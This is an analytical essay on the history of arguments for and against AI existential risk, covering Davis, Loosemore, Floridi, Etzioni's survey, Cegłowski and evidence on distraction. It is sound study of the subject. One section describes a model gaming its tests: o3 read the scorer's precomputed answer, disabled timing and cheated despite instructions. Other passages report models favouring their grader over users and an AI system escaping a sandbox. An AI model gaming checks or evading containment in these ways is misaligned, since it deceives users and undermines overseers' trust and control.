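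*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online post that appeared before MIRI's reply, examined Davis's idea of dead judges more closely. Its writer liked the idea and hoped it would enter the debate, but found gaps. The machine might build a second AI with slightly weaker safeguards, which the judges might have thought foolish but not immoral. Nobody knows what they would have said about inventions they never imagined. The writer also pointed out that the judges could be alive, since programmers could specify what a living person would have disapproved of as of 2015. Bensinger added that Bostrom himself wanted a machine's values to refer to something fixed at a particular time. Davis's idea was therefore closer to Bostrom's own programme than his review suggests.

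### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The distinction between understanding values and adopting them applies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A machine that learns what people consider moral has learned one more fact about the world. In Russell's formula, this improves P, the machine's estimate of what will happen, but does not change U, the value it gives to each result. Exceptions to the thesis include a machine whose goal is to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

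The thesis refutes the belief that intelligence must bring benevolence, but it does not refute Davis. He needed only for high intelligence and a decent goal to be compatible, and the thesis implies that they are.

The orthogonality thesis also leaves open how often any combination of intelligence and goals will occur. Suppose engineers could give a powerful machine any of a thousand goals, 990 of which would be disastrous. The chance of disaster would be 99% if they chose at random, but 2% if their methods led them to one of the ten good goals 98 times out of 100. The thesis is equally true in both cases. To show that disaster was likely and not just possible, the advocates needed a further premise, that the available methods are bad at arriving at good goals. Their main reasons for believing this were that human values are complicated and that a powerful machine could turn a small mistake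 into a large one. But Davis denied this premise, and citing the orthogonality thesis against him does nothing to support it. Melanie Mitchell later attacked the thesis itself, arguing that a machine's goals would develop along with its intelligence.

### Loosemore's complaint about dumb superintelligence

Bensinger had already written a blog post answering Richard Loosemore of Wells College in New York State, whose argument he thought resembled Davis's. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) went further than Davis and called the advocates' scenarios logically incoherent. He criticised a MIRI passage in which a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia. Loosemore wrote that people would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed this, yet MIRI called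 the machine superintelligent.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley-faces. Hibbard objected that the machine would have to be smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore argued that the advocates had assumed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine never doubts its conclusions. In his view, a real superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague and its reasoning is fallible. If its programmers told it that the plan to drug everyone came from a design error, it would have to take them seriously. The scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care", and Loosemore thought that such a machine would contain a contradiction, notice it and redesign itself to be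 safe.

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter explained that Yudkowsky's machine believes its makers when they protest that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but has no motive to do anything about it. The machine's "I don't care" is therefore not a claim to be infallible.

Some invented numbers show why there is no contradiction. Suppose the machine gives the dopamine plan 100 points for happiness and a plan to build good schools and hospitals 60 points. It is 99% sure that its programmers would object to the dopamine. If its goal counts only happiness, their objection changes nothing. Now suppose the programmers had included a penalty of D points for any plan they would object to. The dopamine plan then scores

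100 − 0.99 × D

and the schools and hospitals win once D is above about 40. A more intelligent machine may be 99.9% sure of the objection where a duller one is 99% sure. It will not supply a D that its designers left out.

Davis could reply that the designers should include it. Yudkowsky objected that a machine whose goal depends on its programmers' approval could rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore fairly asked why a machine with orders to check first would rewire anybody before checking. Davis's use of dead people as judges avoids this problem more simply, since nobody can rewire them. The machine would still have to estimate what they would have said, and it could be wrong.

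Loosemore had a stronger case about how people would build such machines. He said the advocates were picturing a logical reasoner with its goal written down in one place. He expected networks in which many weak constraints jointly determine an answer, so that one bad constraint could not take over. He thought human minds worked this way, so he could point to seven billion working examples of his design and none of the logical kind. Language models are much closer to his picture, since training spreads their knowledge and behavioral tendencies across billions of numbers. They are therefore a partial test of his prediction that such machines would detect and correct conflicts with their makers' intentions.

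### Davis in 2019

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a research group, interviewed Davis at length (*Conversation with Ernie Davis*, 2019). According to Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, the group was documenting the arguments of people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI, and it approached Davis because of his expertise and his review of Bostrom.

This time Davis came close to the "too stupid" framing. He said that AIs doing the wrong thing through "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design" was a very large problem. He meant the designers' incompetence, a description that would also fit the advocates' paper-clip machine, whose designers gave it a ridiculous goal. He disagreed with the advocates about the remedy. Engineers routinely plan for failure and build in safety features, and he thought doing the same would be enough for AI. He found Yudkowsky's work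 and Russell's proposal for machines that stay unsure of what people want "too clever by half".

Davis was about to publish *Rebooting AI* (2019) with the psychologist Gary Marcus, and he told AI Impacts that its chapter "Trust" gave their joint opinion at length. They argued that any intelligence comparable to a human one needs common sense, and that a machine with common sense will realise there is no point in turning the world into paper clips or committing mass murder on the way to fetch the milk. Marcus had sounded more like the advocates in a 2012 *New Yorker* article that Loosemore quotes, where he warned that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip.

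The words "no point" assume that the machine shares human standards. Turning the world into paper clips is pointless to people, but not to a machine that values only paper clips. With common sense, that machine would know how absurd people find its plan, and it could use that knowledge to hide the plan. People who discussed the interview online objected that Davis had treated common sense as a single thing. It includes both "fire is hot" and "killing is bad", but a machine could learn the first without being guided by the second. One of them strengthened Davis's case by suggesting that a method able to teach a machine everything else people take for granted might also teach it that killing is bad. The same reader doubted that this would work, because a method can be very good at learning how the world is but poor at learning how to act in it.

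Someone had also told Davis that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,000 years. He answered that nobody needs the ultimate solution, only machines that avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil things". This was his best point, and Bensinger had not addressed it in his remarks about moral disagreement.

Davis had slightly changed his view on switching a machine off. He still thought it easy to build a robot that cannot block its own off switch, but he now made exceptions for malicious builders and for a machine that people could not do without because it ran the power grid. The online commenter on his review had raised the second problem years earlier, in a list of ways a machine might behave well until the switch no longer mattered.

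The other large disagreement was over whether more intelligence reliably brings more power. Davis had doubted this in his review, remarking that elephants have far bigger brains than mice. He had also written that running faster only saves time. Bensinger replied that saving time was the whole worry, since a group of artificial scientists thinking a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He allowed that slow physical experiments might hold them back. He also thought that someone sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become dominant.

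In 2019 Davis guessed the opposite about a modern genius who arrives in a Neolithic village, saying that the villagers "can kill him no matter how intelligent he is". When Long brought up Bensinger's example without its technology, Davis said he had missed or forgotten it. The two stories differ mainly in what the traveller brings. A machine that people have connected to banks, factories and laboratories is better equipped than a lone stranger, so whether people could stop it depends partly on how much they connect it to.

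Davis put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of the world's major problems within 200 years at less than 1 in 100, though he thought serious harm from people misusing AI was fairly likely. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years, but his estimate covers another 150 years after that. If human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving within the 200 years, his estimate implies that the chance of it then becoming a major problem of its own accord is below about 1.25%. So nearly all of his confidence comes from believing that such machines would be easy to control, and very little from expecting them to be far off.

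Long asked Davis what would change his mind, and Davis gave three possibilities. The first was startling progress on machine understanding, which would shorten his timeline and make the problem harder. The second was the discovery that some kinds of AI "inherently turned toward single minded pursuit of malevolence or toward their own purposes", which he thought wildly unlikely but not unimaginable. The third was a social change in which people started building dangerous systems uncontrollably.

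### Progress in understanding

Davis said progress would be startling if a program could answer all the questions in a set he had designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, or if it could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. He thought the field would first have to abandon its reliance on deep learning, and that this progress would then take decades. Within a few years, language models built on deep learning were reading stories and answering questions about them. His first condition has come true, and by his own account that should have shortened his timeline.

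The same progress supports part of Davis's case against MIRI. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written in 2023, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said. MIRI's writers had warned that specifying human values well enough for a machine to pursue them safely would be hard. Barnett replied that engineers would soon be able to ask a language model whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. This is close to Davis's proposal about the dead judges, except that the model draws on a large part of the written record of human opinion instead of a few biographies.

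In a note he later added to his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which critics often cite, Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. The essay was about how complicated those values are, which affects what people need to make a machine want.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always distinguished between an AI understanding human values and caring about them. But he shows that MIRI also described specifying those values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and he thinks it should admit that this part now looks easier. He quotes an ally of Yudkowsky's who conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people in general science.

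That concession weakens the argument about the order of work. Bensinger had imagined engineers writing goals for a machine that did not yet know what the words meant. Developers of language models first train a system on large amounts of text, which gives it a working knowledge of human morality, and only then train it to behave in particular ways. Developers can therefore now test in practice Davis's question about what would stop engineers from using a machine's understanding.

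Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he quotes a passage from MIRI that shows why understanding values is separate from caring about them. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that made them, but their desires stay the same.

### Models that know they are cheating

Some of the clearest evidence on that separate matter comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. METR gave AI models programming and research problems. In one, it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a certain calculation. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring system for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the scorer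 time the calculation.

Older programs that gamed their scores could not tell what their designers wanted, but o3 could to some extent. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On a different task, METR's added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had tried its tasks, although they earned money for high scores.

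METR's evidence has limits. Across one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs, though METR may have missed some cases. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in another set, where the model could see the whole scoring program, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. On some tasks o3 answered that its actions did fit the user's wishes. It may have treated the tests as games in which tricks are fair, and may have noticed that the story about the scientists was contrived. Its ten answers also came after it had produced the plan, so they show that it could recognise the plan as unwanted, not that it had considered this when choosing the plan. Still, its private reasoning in flagged cases, which OpenAI shared with METR, contained thoughts about cheating much like those in its visible output.

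Bensinger was right that a system can represent what people want and still do something else. Loosemore's prediction did badly, because a network of the general kind he favoured could identify that its behaviour conflicted with its user's intentions but did not correct itself. Davis's remark that there was no technical difficulty also looks too confident. Every developer has a reason to eliminate cheating, because it annoys customers, yet METR had seen it in models from more than one company.

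These tricks do not show that o3 had "turned toward its own purposes" in the sense that would have changed Davis's mind, because o3 described them openly, most were easy to spot, and METR judged them relatively benign. Davis could attribute them to incompetent design, since the scoring programs had holes, and METR's preferred remedy of repairing those holes would suit him too. METR suggested not punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it, because punishment may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

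Davis had asked about something inherent in certain types of system, and a later experiment is more informative on that question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, starts from the difficulty of telling why a model behaves as it does. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader, the system that scores its answers in training, prefers one style of code, and the model then adopts that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too and be trying to help them.

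To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents that made them believe the grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then tested which one the models would do. The models were versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

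This removes some of the doubt that METR's tests leave. A model that cheats on a test may have misjudged what the user would mind, but here the researchers had supplied the users' wishes and the grader's separately. The result also fits Davis's word "inherently" better, because the tendency grew as training continued and nobody had written it in as a goal. In the picture Bensinger worked with in 2015, the danger came instead from programmers' mistakes in writing down the goal.

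It does not fully meet Davis's condition, for two reasons. Developers give the models they release safety training, which might reverse the trend. Also, a model that tries to please its grader is pursuing the purposes of its training process, which differs from being malevolent or having an independent plan. An advocate would answer that this difference matters less as such models become more capable, because a clever enough system could also get a grader's approval by deceit.

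Marcus now takes the alignment problem more seriously than one would expect from the argument about paper clips and common sense. He reviewed the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, and thought it deeply flawed. But according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he agreed that nobody can rule out a rogue AI and that nobody currently has a way to make machines behave compatibly with people. In 2019, Davis expected engineers to build in a moral sense "when it becomes necessary".

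## Etzioni, Floridi and Cegłowski on distance and distraction

Davis was willing to wait until machines needed a moral sense before giving them one, which assumes that people will have time to build it. In 2016 Etzioni, Floridi and Cegłowski argued more directly that AI was too weak to justify long-term worry. None of them quoted the slogan about stupid machines, but they argued for the last two of its five claims, that very capable AI is remote and that worrying about it distracts people from present harm. Bundy repeated the argument about distraction a year later.

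### Floridi's tree

The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) wrote in the *Financial Times* in January, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, that Musk was mistaken to call AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Floridi argued that Deep Blue and Watson have no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and do not have even a mouse's intelligence. They succeed, he said, because people adapt the world to them, just as carmakers build factories around their robots rather than sending them out into the world to build cars. His robot vacuum cleaner, he wrote, would get better at cleaning the floor but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

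Floridi also attacked forecasts such as Kurzweil's, which extrapolate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors in a computer doubles every two years. Gordon Moore himself had said that the trend was becoming unreliable, and it measures computing power, not intelligence. Floridi compared progress with existing technology to climbing a tree, which brings the climber no closer to having a way to the moon.

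The tree analogy is the best part of Floridi's column because it explains how steady progress could mislead people. If the technology of 2016 was a tree, improvements to it were no evidence that very capable AI was near. But to call the anxiety "scientifically unjustified", Floridi also needed to show that nobody would build a rocket, and the improvements were no evidence of that.

Floridi's point about mental life is weaker still. He admits that machines can "outsmart us, outperform us and replace us" in a growing number of tasks. In Russell's formula, a machine is dangerous if it predicts outcomes well but assigns them the wrong values, even if it has no inner experience.

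The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today* (2016) appeared a week later. It makes one sound argument, that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen, and concedes that no machine is about to take over. The rest is poor. It appeals to the fame of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and calls Floridi a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher. It also relies on Moore's law without answering either of his objections to it. Worst of all, it accepts his picture of the danger as a machine that becomes conscious, and so does not challenge his main premise.

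The Next Web found an error in one piece of Floridi's evidence. He had quoted a program from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in imitating human conversation. A judge told the program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web pointed out that this answer came from the 2014 contest, not the 2015 one, and that the program had scored 107 out of a possible 120 points for its answers.

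Language models now answer the parking question easily. They grew out of the neural networks that researchers were already using in 2016, so some of the technology Floridi dismissed led to much more capable machines. He could reply that language models have no mental life either, but if that is true, it confirms that mental life is a poor guide to what a machine can do.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. His article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016 under a headline that said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent his questionnaire to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions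 to the field. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question: when will we achieve it? Of the 80 people who replied:

- none chose the next 10 years;
- 7.5%, or six people, chose 10 to 25 years;
- 67.5%, or 54 people, chose more than 25 years;
- 25%, or 20 people, chose never.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He could therefore count 74 of the 80 on his side.

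Etzioni was trying to replace an earlier survey that Bostrom had used in his book. Müller and Bostrom had invited 549 people to take that survey in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also asked how soon much more capable machines would follow and how good or bad the result would be for humanity.

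| | Etzioni | Müller and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 193 AAAI fellows | 549 people in four groups |
| Replies | 80 (41%) | 170 (31%) |
| Question about timing | When will we achieve superintelligence? (four boxes) | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
| Main result on timing | 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" | Medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 |
| Question about harm | None | Probabilities for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe" |
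| Main result on harm | None | Average of 31% for the two bad outcomes |

Neither sample is ideal. Two of the four groups in the older survey had attended conferences that Müller had organised, alone or with Bostrom, and the two men told invitees that the results would go into Bostrom's book. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also stayed away. They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether this had happened.

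The group most comparable with Etzioni's was the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, whose median dates MIRI had used in 2014. Only 29 of them replied. On average, they gave a 60% chance to a good outcome, 13% to a bad one and 8% to an existential catastrophe. People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of catastrophe at 24%. The well-known result that experts see about a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome therefore depends considerably on the answers of Bostrom's own conference guests.

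### Why "more than 25 years" is not "no threat"

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that he had stated what experts thought about a threat without asking them about it. Russell had filled in the questionnaire himself and ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni then counted him among the people who saw no danger.

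Researchers with very different opinions could tick the "more than 25 years" box in Etzioni's survey. One may expect superintelligence in 2060 and think it will be harmless. Another may expect it on the same date and give a 20% chance that it will be catastrophic. A third, who thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, would also tick the box because it is still the most likely option. If he too gives a 20% chance of catastrophe once such a machine exists, he believes there is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of a catastrophe from a machine built by 2041. Nobody would call that "no threat", yet all three answers look the same in Etzioni's data.

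The two surveys were also compatible. Among the most-cited researchers, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050, and the median estimate of the chance that far more capable machines would follow within 30 years was 50%. Someone with those views would expect superintelligence well after 2041, and so would tick Etzioni's third box.

Dafoe and Russell also corrected a misreading of Bostrom, who had written that his argument did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough. They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They answered the experts who said "never" with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

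These comparisons refute the rule that people may ignore anything more than 25 years away, but they do not show that early work on AI would be useful. Climate scientists could already measure the process they were worried about, and its cause was well known. And while Rutherford wrongly dismissed nuclear energy, many AI researchers wrongly promised human-level machines within a generation, as Bundy often pointed out.

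Dafoe and Russell also presented Müller and Bostrom's survey too favorably. They wrote that more than half of the top researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but did not mention that only 29 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Etzioni's survey had more respondents and a better response rate, but the question it asked was a problem.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted by e-mail. He said he thought everyone agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks, that they should judge the risk of AI from data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said that his article had offered unique data. He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", and said of the remaining differences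 that "time will tell".

Later, larger surveys included the question he had left out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers as its benchmark. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, but a very worried minority raised the mean to 16.2%.

Etzioni took a better position elsewhere than in his article. He told Inverse that dangerous AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but that nothing about it was urgent. In 2020 he described what would make it urgent. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an online summary, lists his warning signs: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that can formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as parking-space puzzles. This is a serious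 proposal because it gives people signs to watch for and a point at which to change their minds. It works only if the signs appear long enough before the danger for people to do what is needed.

### Cegłowski's drains

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". His text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is a very funny attack on Bostrom, and people still recommend it, as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) did in June 2026. It begins with a fair summary of Bostrom's premises, and even Cegłowski's opponents praised that summary. It then gives eleven arguments that the premises are wrong and eleven more about what believing them does to people.

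Some arguments in the first group concern how far off dangerous AI is. Cegłowski said AI was succeeding because engineers fed huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. He argued that nobody could open up such a network and find a part to improve, so it could not redesign itself as Bostrom's scenario requires. He also argued that intelligent creatures need a long childhood. An AI would have to learn from people at human speed, so its makers would spend decades raising it before it could enslave anyone.

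MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in January 2017, answers him point by point. It accepts that self-improvement may be far off and repeats that the case for starting work does not depend on its being close. It answers his point about childhood with a calculation. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in 20 years, about as many as Britain's health service sees in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical practice.

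The arithmetic is persuasive about how quickly a machine can take in recorded experience, but less so about skills that nobody has written down, which were closer to what Cegłowski meant. Still, developers now train language models on a large part of the written record, and the training does not take decades.

Cegłowski also argued that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they could not write a flawless moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. MIRI agreed that nobody should try, and said that a sensible plan would give early machines limited tasks and leave room for errors. But if engineers usually get things wrong, people have more reason to fear a powerful machine, so Cegłowski's argument supports the advocates' fears even though it weakens their hopes of a solution.

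Cegłowski ended with the charge of distraction. He quoted John Rich's warning that if everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains", many people will die of cholera. The drains stood for surveillance, careless automation and the power that machine learning gives some people over others. Cegłowski thought his industry had built "a very powerful system of social control" and put it in the hands of people distracted by a crazy idea. He suspected that the idea also made the surveillance worse, since anyone who thinks data will lead to superintelligence will want to collect as much as possible.

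Cegłowski compares this with the atomic bomb. Before the first test, physicists at Los Alamos worked out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He asks his audience to imagine that they had thought only about that risk and forgotten they were making nuclear weapons. This is his most powerful image because the bomb did its harm by working as its makers intended.

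The Manhattan Project physicists checked whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and doing so did not stop anyone from thinking about the weapons. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has laws like that for machine intelligence, so a similar calculation would take longer and leave more doubt, which is an argument for more people working on it.

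### Lead time

One of MIRI's two replies to the charge of distraction was that people who start to take one danger seriously will probably notice related ones too. MIRI offered no data for this, and Cegłowski had offered none for the opposite claim.

The other was MIRI's 2014 argument that harder problems need more lead time, now with a comparison of the possible losses. People lose very little by starting early if the dangers turn out to be easy to avert, but they lose a great deal by starting late if the dangers are hard to avert yet manageable.

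If the work takes 20 years, it must begin at least 20 years before the machine arrives. Somebody who was sure in 2017 that the machine would arrive in 2057 could safely wait until 2037, but nobody was sure. The most-cited researchers, by their median answers, had given a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. On those figures, a 20-year programme that began in 2017 already had more than a 10% chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay increased that chance. Russell later used a version of this argument against the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

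This answers Etzioni's claim that nothing was urgent, if MIRI was right about *L*. MIRI had reasons to think the problem was hard but no way to measure how hard. Early work also has to be the right kind. If people in 2017 could not guess how the machines would be built, ten years of preparation might leave them no better off than one year at the end. Someone who believes this would naturally favor Etzioni's policy of watching for warning signs.

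MIRI's argument that people "lose very little" by starting early is not enough to answer Cegłowski, who had said that they lose a lot of time, money and talent that might have gone into solving present problems. MIRI could be right only if early work on AI risk drew little attention away from those problems.

To its credit, MIRI listed five beliefs whose loss would make it much more sympathetic to the critic, which neither Dennett nor MIRI's own 2014 response had done. They include the orthogonality thesis and the belief that self-improvement can feed on itself, with doubling times nearer to weeks than to years. None of the five is about distraction, so Cegłowski would not have challenged any of them even by proving that every dollar spent on superintelligence came out of the budget for present harms.

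MIRI also did not address Cegłowski's point about surveillance, saying that data collection seemed to have nothing to do with aligning AI. That was probably true for a researcher in Berkeley, but he was talking about the people who ran the industry.

### Evidence about distraction

The distraction charge came back strongly after ChatGPT appeared. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) published the first systematic test of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

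Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the last saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

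The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if distraction worked as critics feared. The 0.12 rise could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

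One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the result fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a non-significant change of 0.11 points in the other direction. A modest effect on how seriously people take present harms therefore remains possible, but the best attempt to repeat the result failed.

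In all groups of the third experiment, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias and lost jobs, and more likely to cause them than existential ones. Whatever effect the advocates had on public opinion, they had not made people forget the immediate harms.

These results count against the simplest form of the charge. They also give little support to MIRI's claim that attention to one danger *helps* attention to others. The only clear sign of that is the 0.18 in the first experiment. Hoes's wording in the University of Zurich announcement is more careful than her paper's title. She says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

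The experiments do not test the most important form of the charge, that concern about superintelligence diverts money and lawmakers' time from present problems. Survey respondents can say they are very worried about every risk, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to research on superintelligence cannot give the same million to people who audit hiring software, and a parliament has limited time for AI bills. Five headlines in one afternoon are also a poor substitute for years of lobbying. The participants were members of the public, whereas Cegłowski had accused the heads of technology companies. A review of the field, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open.

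The debate over money and politics rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report that researchers who study present harms complain of losing funding, students and governments' attention to people who worry about extinction, and that the other camp disputes this. They also found that the two camps support many of the same policies. Where they do, one law can serve both, so time spent on it is not taken from either.

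Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction creates hype, which draws investment into AI and away from the people AI harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests this step by step and finds a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid progress that followed made people afraid. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract people from current harms.

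Some evidence also suggests that talk of extinction moves people less than either side assumed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. If they are right, Cegłowski had less to fear from the advocates' publicity than he thought, and MIRI had less reason to expect its cause to draw attention to more immediate problems.

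### The dates in 2026

We have since learned more about how distant superintelligence is than about whether worrying about it is a distraction. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about advanced AI, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), AI that a company would rather employ than the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to the superintelligence Etzioni asked about.

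Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a figure by now was less than 4%.

This weakens Cegłowski's argument from actual AI. He was right that data and neural networks would drive progress in the field, but he was wrong to think that such systems could not help to improve themselves. They do so by writing code and running experiments, much as human researchers do, and nobody has to find the right part of the network to adjust. This does not yet confirm MIRI's belief in doubling times of weeks.

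Superintelligence had not arrived by March 2026, ten years after Etzioni's survey, as all his respondents had predicted. If it arrives in 2027, the six people who chose 10 to 25 years will have been right and the other 74 wrong. The older survey would be harder to fault, because its respondents gave probabilities. The year 2027 falls between the most-cited researchers' median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, so it would be earlier than most of them expected but within the range they allowed for. Experts also disagreed widely. Slate Star Codex noted that in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Dafoe helped to run and 352 researchers answered, some were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035 while others gave it 20% or less by 2100.

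The new forecast deserves some suspicion. Lifland and colleagues published it in a hurry, warned of possible errors in the modelling and could not say with confidence why their earlier model had failed. Their dates have moved before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Other forecasters have also moved closer, though some have moved less. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

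The difference between 2027 and 2030 hardly matters for the lead-time argument. MIRI thought in 2014 that the safety problem might need several decades of work, and both dates are less than two decades after that. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align the machines they are about to build. Somebody who read Etzioni's article in 2016 and decided to look at the subject again in 25 years would not return to it until 2041.

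In October 2026, Etzioni debated the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known AI-risk advocates, and described the result in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni 2026). They disagreed about whether to blame a rogue AI or human error for an incident that summer in which an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox. They agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and that an AI system should have only the access it needs.

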